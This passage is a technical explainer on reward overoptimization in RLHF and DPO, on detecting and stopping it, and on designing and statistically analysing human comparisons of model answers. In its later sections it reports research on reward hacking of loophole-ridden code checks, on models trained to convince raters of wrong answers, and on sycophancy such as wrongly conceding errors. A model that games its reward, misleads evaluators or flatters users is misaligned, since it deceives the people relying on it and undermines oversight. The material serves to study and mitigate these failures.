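Fresh labels can move the peak too. If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·ln k. At the invented peak for b = 0.40, splitting the run in two would add 1.2 to the original 1.8. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which becomes less plausible as rounds get shorter. New labels may also be harder to learn from. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained Anthropic's models roughly every week on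 comparisons of the latest policies' answers. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on the original test pairs but 67% on pairs from newer policies. Crowdworkers still clearly preferred the retrained policies.

### Extreme errors and small drift

Staying close to the reference model can fail as a safeguard when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that when the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference model close to zero, while being no better than that model.

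Suppose that one reference answer in a million has an error above 1,000, and one in ten billion has an error above 100,000. A policy that gives answers with an error above 1,000 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.08 nats. A policy that gives answers with an error above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers gets the same gain with 0.0013 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving answers with an error above 1,000 1% of the time would take about 5,000 nats.

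Errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality are much less dangerous. The paper also proves that, with such errors, loosening the KL penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

The researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring input they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

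These tests make the catastrophic case look unlikely for reward models of that kind, though Kwa and colleagues measured the scores, not the errors. The tests don't rule out ordinary overoptimization. Quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the errors of real reward models must violate one of the theorem's conditions, most likely independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward.

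### Scoring with a second reward model

Developers of real systems have no gold reward, but they can hold back some preference data to train a second reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one and scored the answers with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, because the policy had begun to exploit errors that the other model didn't share. Larger reward models were less prone to this than smaller ones.

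The test can miss problems because the two reward models may make the same mistakes. Both were trained on comparisons from the same pool of crowdworkers, so if those workers liked confident answers too much, both models would score confident answers too highly and their scores would not diverge. Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with half as many comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that having less data makes overoptimization worse. A developer can avoid this by training the main reward model on most of the data and checking it with a reward model trained on data from another source.

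Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, reward rose almost in proportion to the square root of KL. They argue that this happens because, for small changes to the policy, KL grows with the square of the change but reward grows only in proportion to it. If a run has gained 1 point of reward when KL reaches 4 nats, it should have gained about 2 points in total by 16 nats.

This relationship makes training more predictable, and Bai and colleagues hoped it might help detect unexpected behavior. But it describes only the proxy reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the proxy score also ended up growing roughly in line with d, long after the gold reward had started to fall. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy. The ratings improved a lot during training but did not match the reward model's predictions.

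Further training can make a policy worse on some prompts while still improving it on others. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. These policies' scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the top end of the scores in the reward model's training data, where there were few examples to learn from, while their scores on helpfulness prompts were still well inside the normal range. An average over all prompts would have hidden this cause. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

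### Overoptimization in DPO

Training a policy with DPO can still go on for too long, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

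For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore well supported, but these fits don't establish its exact formula.

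Statistics from the training run were almost no help in predicting the decline in win rate. A DPO-trained policy implies a reward for every answer, so developers can check how often it gives the preferred answer in a held-out pair the higher reward. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relationship with the win rate, and the training loss was no better as a predictor. Penalizing length changed the win rate at a given KL but did not prevent the decline.

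Part of the cause is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the reference model considers answers A, B and C equally likely, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% therefore fits the data as well as one that gives A and B 50% each, even though nobody has judged C. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

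### Detecting the decline early

Since 2025 several groups have looked for signs of overoptimization that don't require new human labels. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps only what helps to predict preferences. Answers that exploit the reward model tend to fall far from the supervised model's answers in this representation. Their method calculates how likely each distance would be for a supervised answer and flags answers with a probability below a threshold such as 1%. With this threshold, the policy looks normal if 1% of its answers are flagged. If the share rises during training, exploitation is probably spreading.

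Miao and colleagues found this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, but they relied on GPT-4 to identify the exploitative answers. An unusual answer may also be better than anything the supervised model would write.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) links reward hacking to an excessive increase in a measure computed from the policy's own activations. The measure is the sum of the absolute values entering the final layer minus the same sum for the values leaving it, averaged over the tokens of an answer. It grows gradually during reinforcement learning, and some increase is normal, so developers would still need to establish how much is too much for their own model.

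*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's activations to keep the reward model up to date during training. It also reports that late in training the reward model often gave nearly identical scores to all the answers to a prompt. Developers can watch for this by logging the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt.

An evaluation score from outside the training loop may be more useful than any of these internal signals. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping jobs on platforms that run many customers' RLHF training:

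| Stopping rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop every job at a fixed point | Stopped 64.5% of healthy jobs |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | Caught 38.3% of overoptimized jobs and stopped 24.7% of healthy ones |
| Stop on the evaluation score | Stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimized |

The training loss failed to distinguish healthy runs from overoptimized ones because it leveled off at about the same stage in both. The fixed rule saved the most computing time, so it would look like the best choice to anyone who measured only efficiency. The third rule depends on an evaluation score that tracks quality, which is hard to get for open-ended answers.

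Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict hacking before training starts. They recorded 325 runs on programming problems whose automatic checks had loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. A model that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Their simulator used ten runs of a small model to predict the median onset for eight training recipes on a larger one. Its error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe.

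The method needs a reliable detector of hacked answers, which preference training usually lacks. But its finding that repeated runs of the same recipe began hacking at different steps probably still applies, so a stopping point that is safe for one run may be too late for the next.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers should save checkpoints throughout the run, because the last one may not be the best. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so checkpoints saved at regular intervals are about evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL. For DPO, developers should save several checkpoints within the first quarter of the first pass through the data.

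The next step is to plot reward against KL, using answers to prompts held out from training. A second reward model that played no part in training should score the same answers. Ideally it comes from different preference data and a different base model. Developers can put both sets of scores on a common scale in the same way as when they measure score spread, with the starting policy's average set to zero. The result might look like this invented example:

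| KL from the reference model | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model used in training | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Second reward model | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The first row rises linearly with d, so it can't be used to choose when to stop training. The second row peaks somewhere between 16 and 25 nats. Any errors shared by the two reward models will inflate both rows at high KL, so human preference probably peaks earlier than the second row does. The checkpoints at 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats are worth testing.

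Before paying for comparisons, developers should look at the answers. The simplest check is average length. Repeated phrasing is almost as easy to measure, by comparing the share of the checkpoint's answers that contain each five-word sequence with the reference model's share. If advice to see a therapist appears in 1% of the reference model's answers and 20% of the checkpoint's, training has probably taught the policy to repeat a phrase that the reward model overrates. Developers should also compare the use of emojis and formatting. They should run these checks separately for each type of prompt, because Bai and colleagues saw uneven progress across types.

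People should then compare several checkpoints with the reference model. Because the peak is broad, raters may not be able to tell neighboring checkpoints apart, so widely spaced ones are more informative. If two checkpoints do equally well, the one with the lower KL is usually safer because it has had less opportunity to exploit the reward model or lose other abilities. The winner of several noisy comparisons will have been partly lucky, so people should measure its margin over the reference model again on new prompts.

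## How should people compare two models' answers?

In a human comparison, a rater sees a prompt and one answer from each of two models, then chooses the better answer. The result depends on the design of the comparison as well as on the models. Three published evaluations differ on most of the design choices:

| | Stiennon and colleagues | InstructGPT | *Llama 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Summaries by the authors of Reddit posts | Supervised model with 175 billion parameters | ChatGPT and other chatbots |
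| Prompts | Reddit posts | Test set of 3,196 | 4,173 against ChatGPT |
| Raters | Contractors whom the researchers trained | About 40 screened contractors and a held-out group | Three per pair |
| Format | 9-point scale of confidence that one summary is better | Ratings from 1 to 7, then a ranking | 7-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" |
| Agreement | 73% | 72.6%, or 77.3% in the held-out group | 0.37–0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure |
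| Main result | Raters preferred the largest policy about 70% of the time | Raters preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses against ChatGPT |

### The baseline

The natural baseline for preference training is the supervised model it started from, and InstructGPT's 73.4% (±2) win rate was measured against such a baseline. Its 85% win rate against GPT-3 partly reflects supervised fine-tuning and poor prompting of GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers, the win rate fell to 71% (±4). Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt.

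Win rates against a shared baseline are a poor guide to how two models would do against each other. T0, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets, won 26.8% of its comparisons with a supervised baseline. Given InstructGPT's win rate against the same baseline, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that InstructGPT would beat T0 about 88% of the time. In direct comparisons, it won 79% (±4). Developers choosing between two checkpoints should therefore compare them directly.

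Human-written baselines can be weak. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the reference summaries in a news dataset 5.54 out of 7 on average and the articles' first three sentences 6.23. To find out why, the researchers read 143 of these comparisons, including 20 in which labelers had strongly preferred the first three sentences. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries had probably come from "highlights" on news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

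The baseline's settings matter too. Meta ran ChatGPT with Llama 2's system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. When ChatGPT ran without it, Llama 2's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts.

### The prompts

Evaluators should use prompts that resemble real use and were not used in training. Customers had written InstructGPT's test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results. Developers can also tune a model to a test set without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta withheld its human-evaluation prompts from the teams building the models.

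The prompts used to evaluate Llama 2 covered factual questions, writing, language assistance, recommendations and dialogue, but not coding or reasoning. Llama 2 did better than ChatGPT on factual questions and worse on language assistance, so a different mix of prompts would have changed the overall result. Meta lists the mix of prompts among the evaluation's limits, along with their small number compared with the range of real uses. Raters also judged only the last answer in a conversation. Meta suggests it would be more interesting to have people complete a task with the model and rate the whole experience.

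Evaluators should sample answers at the temperature users will get. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero because it produced better summaries. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior being tested.

### The raters

Stiennon and colleagues gave new labelers paid training, with immediate feedback on some comparisons about which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues also screened labelers for agreement with their own rankings, and for skill at recognizing and handling sensitive content. Screening for agreement removes careless labelers, but it also removes careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'.

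InstructGPT's held-out labelers produced none of its training data and took no screening test, but they agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labelers did. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to a similar degree, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than the habits of its own labelers. But both groups came from the same two vendors, so the result is weaker evidence about people outside that labor market.

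Raters' standards can also drift during a long project. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare the supervised model's summaries with the reference summaries in most batches. The share of votes for each stayed roughly constant.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) describes its raters in more detail. It compares interactive interfaces that language models build in response to a query. The researchers hired 428 people through Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, and paid them $16 an hour. All were native English speakers in the United States who regularly used chatbots, had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks. Three of them judged each pair on seven criteria and on overall quality. Readers can therefore tell whose preferences are missing, including those of people without degrees, people in other countries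 and people new to chatbots.

*DARC* (2026) describes an attempt to get both variety and consistency. The researchers recruited raters for their diverse preferences, had them score a shared set of examples, and gave them feedback on how to interpret the instructions. This kind of feedback corrects misunderstandings, but it can also make raters' preferences less diverse. The feedback should explain what the criteria mean and let raters decide which answer they prefer.

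### The instructions

InstructGPT's final evaluation told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could put helpfulness first if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Meta asked its raters which answer was better, defined as "helpful while also being safe and honest", and left them to decide how to weigh the three. Because the same answer could win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, evaluators should publish the exact wording they use.

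Asking raters separate questions about each answer can show why one won. InstructGPT's raters also marked whether each answer invented facts. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The largest policy beat the supervised model on all four, most clearly on coverage. Its summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the reference summaries.

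Having people read the answers before the source text can also help. Before seeing the original post or comparing two summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

Evaluators should also measure differences that the instructions leave open, such as length. Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries than the references. To estimate how length affected the votes, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each vote from the source of each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They estimated that the largest policy's win rate would be about 65% if the summaries were equally long, five points lower than its raw win rate.

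### Choices, ratings and ties

Raters agree more when they choose between two outputs than when they rate each one, at least for images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged images both ways. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of 612 pairs when they chose directly, compared with 52.7% when the researchers inferred each annotator's choices from their ratings. This may be partly because a rater can give two images the same score and still prefer one. The finding may not fully apply to text, since long answers take more effort to compare than images.

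Ratings provide information that choices don't, because a policy can win 70% of comparisons even if both models' answers are poor. Ratings also help when answers differ too much for a direct comparison. Stiennon and colleagues used ratings to evaluate summaries of news articles because their policies' summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news.

Some evaluators collect both ratings and direct choices. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators rated both answers in each of 50 pairs, and a separate study collected direct choices on 30 pairs. Only one annotator judged each of those 30 pairs, so the second study can't show how often people would agree on a choice.

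Raters should be able to declare a tie, because otherwise they have to guess when two answers seem equally good. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Evaluators should report wins, losses and ties separately, because the win rate depends on how ties are counted. Llama 2's win rate against ChatGPT is 36% if only wins count, 51.8% if ties count as half, and 52.6% if ties are left out.

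Taking a majority vote also changes the win rate. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring the policy on every pair, the policy wins 60% of individual votes, but 64.8% of majority votes among three raters and 68.3% among five. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* uses majority votes, so its win rates are not comparable with averages of single votes.

### Blinding and order

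Raters should not know which model wrote which answer. *DARC* describes a double-blind design in which the researchers removed all system names. The creative-writing study also hid automated scores and other annotators' judgments.

Even when the models' names are hidden, an answer's wording can reveal which model wrote it. In an example that Meta published, ChatGPT's advice on haircuts begins "As an AI language model". Removing such phrases would make the comparison less realistic, because users will see them. Evaluators can instead ask raters afterward to guess which model wrote each answer. If the raters guess well, the blinding has failed, and their opinions of the two companies may have affected their votes.

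Evaluators should randomize which answer appears on the left. If raters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good, a model that always appears on the left will seem to beat an equal opponent by 55% to 45%. Randomizing removes this advantage on average, and the share of votes for the left-hand answer then shows how strongly raters favor that side.

### Agreement beyond chance

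Raters who answer at random will still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each voted at random but kept their own overall share of votes for each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers corresponds to a kappa of 0.45, and the 77.3% among held-out labelers corresponds to 0.55.

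Cohen's kappa applies to two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, and *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* reports a value of 0.525, which its authors call moderate. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

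Researchers often measure disagreement on a 7-point scale by squaring the difference between two raters' scores. The disagreement is then 1 for neighboring points and 36 for opposite ends of the scale.

All these measures can give odd results when raters choose one option much more often than the others. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. Both prefer the policy's answer on 82 pairs and the baseline's on 2. They disagree on the other 16, with each rater preferring the policy's answer on 8 of them. The raters agree 84% of the time, but because each prefers the policy's answer on 90 pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²).

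| Measure | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, votes recorded as policy or baseline | 82% | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, votes recorded as policy or baseline | 82% | 0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa, votes recorded as left or right | 50% | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1, votes recorded as policy or baseline | 18% | 0.80 |

The votes are the same in every row. Recording them by screen position changes kappa because random placement makes each side win about half the time. Gwet's statistic calculates chance agreement differently, and its estimate falls when votes are lopsided. Meta chose this family of measures for Llama 2 because it was the most stable across Meta's comparisons. Meta's values of 0.37 to 0.55 therefore can't be compared with the 0.525 for generated interfaces.

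Kappa can be undefined. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether 400 preferences were still valid, and both said yes every time. Observed and chance agreement were both 100%, so kappa was zero divided by zero. Evaluators should report raw agreement and the full table of votes alongside any chance-corrected measure.

Low agreement between raters may simply mean that the two models are about equally good. Meta found that raters agreed least when the models were closely matched, such as Llama 2 and ChatGPT, and most when one model was clearly better.

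Raters can also disagree because they differ on when to call a tie. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares an LLM judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese and reports kappas between 0.63 and 0.66. When neither the judge nor the person called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. The paper concludes that disagreement was confined to ties, but the judge and the person still chose opposite winners in the other 7% to 12% of these pairs.

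People may also disagree because the instructions are unclear, they are careless, or their tastes differ. Discussion can help distinguish these causes. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of their disagreement may therefore have come from one of them missing a detail, although people also defer to colleagues.

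Raters' random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%, though low agreement between raters doesn't invalidate it. In the simplest model of the noise ceiling, 73% agreement means that a rater picks the answer most people prefer about 84% of the time. If most people would prefer a policy's answers on 60% of prompts, the policy would then win only about 57% of votes.

### The margin of error

Suppose a policy gets 110 wins, 60 losses and 30 ties on 200 prompts, with one vote on each. A win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, so the win rate is (110 + 15)/200, or 62.5%. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the spread of the scores:

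standard error = standard deviation of the scores / √(number of prompts)

The average squared score is (110 × 1 + 30 × ¼)/200, or 0.5875. Subtracting 0.625² gives a variance of 0.197, so the standard deviation is 0.444 and the standard error is 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, on each side, from about 56% to 69%. The policy is very probably better than the baseline on prompts like these, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) would give an interval of almost 7 points on each side. As Miller points out, this formula is valid only when every score is 0 or 1, and it overstates the error when scores can be fractions.

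The same calculation for Llama 2 against ChatGPT, treating each prompt as a single vote, gives 51.8% ± 1.3, which suggests a small lead. The interval reflects only chance variation in prompts, answers and votes. A different choice of settings could matter much more, since removing ChatGPT's system prompt changed Llama 2's share of wins by eight points.

When raters score each answer separately, evaluators should subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and use the spread of these differences to estimate the uncertainty of the comparison. Some prompts are hard for both models, and subtracting removes this shared variation. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison, compared with treating the scores as independent. Asking raters to choose directly between two answers to the same prompt already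 accounts for the shared variation.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Miller also recommends calculating, before an evaluation, whether it could detect the difference of interest. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For a policy that would win a share p of decided comparisons, the number of decided comparisons needed is about

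n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True share of decided comparisons won | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Ties don't help decide which model is better, so they increase the number of prompts needed. If raters declared ties as often as they did for Llama 2 and ChatGPT, getting 780 decided comparisons would take about 1,140 prompts. Random mistakes by raters also increase the number of comparisons needed, from 190 to about 400 if they reduce a 60% win rate to 57%.

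Many published evaluations are smaller than this. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared a model's answers to 150 prompts before and after reinforcement learning, with model names hidden and the order randomized. With one vote per prompt and no ties, a test of that size can reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more. The researchers present the comparison as a check on their automatic results and say they did not aim for statistical power.

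Evaluators should also fix the number of prompts in advance. If they keep checking the votes and stop as soon as the policy is ahead, a significant result is less convincing, because chance will sometimes put a model ahead of one that is equally good.

### Several ratings of one prompt

When three people rate the same pair of answers, their votes are not independent. If the policy happened to write an unusually good answer to that prompt, all three will probably prefer it. Treating 600 votes on 200 prompts as 600 separate observations therefore makes the result look more precise than it is.

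With m votes on each prompt and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same prompt, the variance is larger than that calculation implies by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.4 and m is 3, the factor is 1.8, so the 600 votes are worth about 333 independent ones. With the same spread of scores as in the earlier example, the margins of error are:

| Design | Votes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one vote each | 200 | ±6.1 points |
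| 200 prompts, three votes each, wrongly treated as independent | 600 | ±3.6 points |
| 200 prompts, three votes each, calculated correctly | 600 | ±4.8 points |
| 600 prompts, one vote each | 600 | ±3.6 points |

For a fixed number of votes, spreading them over more prompts reduces the margin of error more than collecting extra votes on each prompt. Meta found that using five annotators per pair instead of three made no significant difference to its results or to agreement between annotators. Evaluators still need several votes on at least some prompts to measure agreement.

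The simplest way to get the correct margin is to average the votes on each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages, one per prompt. When prompts have different numbers of votes, evaluators can use the clustered standard error that Miller recommends:

clustered standard error = √(Σ (sum of deviations within a cluster)²) / number of votes

A cluster is all the votes on one prompt, and a deviation is the difference between a vote's score and the overall average. The formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so the standard error is larger when votes on the same prompt tend to fall on the same side of the average. If the votes are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about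 three times the ordinary one.

Prompts can form clusters too, for example when one customer submits many versions of the same request. This was probably a minor problem in InstructGPT's test set, which averaged only 1.81 prompts per customer. The validation set for its reward model averaged 28, enough that a correlation of only 0.1 between a customer's prompts would nearly double the standard error. Evaluators can take fewer prompts from each customer or treat each customer as one cluster.

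Votes also cluster by rater, because someone who likes detailed answers will prefer them on every prompt. Suppose the share of votes for the policy would vary between raters with a standard deviation of five percentage points, even if each rater judged an unlimited number of prompts. With three raters, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, which extra prompts cannot reduce. With 40 raters, it contributes 0.8 points. Evaluators who want their result to hold for other people therefore need many raters as well as many prompts. They can estimate the combined uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both raters and prompts and recalculating the win rate.

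## When do people prefer the worse answer?

More raters and more prompts narrow the margin of error around a win rate, but they don't correct mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. Raters judge what they can see in the time they have. They notice tone, length and layout at once, but checking a single claim against a long document may take longer than they have for the whole comparison.

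Suppose preference training makes a model's answers more polished, so that they win 70% of comparisons in which the rater notices no error. Suppose it also introduces a factual error into 30% of the answers, while the reference model's answers contain none. Raters spot a third of the errors, and an answer with a spotted error always loses. The trained model then wins 63% of comparisons (0.9 × 70%). If raters spotted every error, it would win 49%.

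### Wrong answers that raters accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this effect on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset, each about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

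The researchers used PPO to train models on three rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments, and another was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The researchers had screened both groups and paid them more for correct judgments.

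| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures describe the same questions. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance after training.

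The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. On QuALITY, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They found that the study's code cut the QuALITY passages to 482 tokens during training and never gave the reward models the passages at all. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, although it could still learn to sound convincing.

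Researchers repeated the training with the Arena reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. Wen and colleagues told the researchers that the information was limited on purpose, because human raters can't check long documents either.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings, so the evidence that raters accepted more wrong answers from the original models still holds. The rerun weakens the claim that standard training usually produces such models. Developers can reduce the risk by checking that the policy, the reward model and the raters all receive the documents needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

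### How confidence hides errors

Raters can also miss errors even when a model has not been trained to win their approval. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make several models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully marked a subset to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

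Even the errors that raters notice may have little influence on their overall judgment. In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 and another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source material did.

Asking raters about accuracy separately only partly solves the problem. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and included some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers still marked these answers as less factual. Their poor overall impression seems to have affected their marks for accuracy.

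Assertiveness correlated with rated quality (0.68), but this does not show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the bias is in the raters, so a more accurate model would give them fewer errors to miss without removing the bias.

### Agreeing with the user

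Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with users or flattering them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences reward sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a logistic regression used those features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely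 to prefer truthful answers.

In another experiment, crowdworkers with no internet access chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. Some of them probably could not tell which answer was true. Flattery can't explain their wrong choices, because these raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs.

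A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates sycophancy from justified agreement by counting an answer as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. An LLM judge first labels the claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The judge matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

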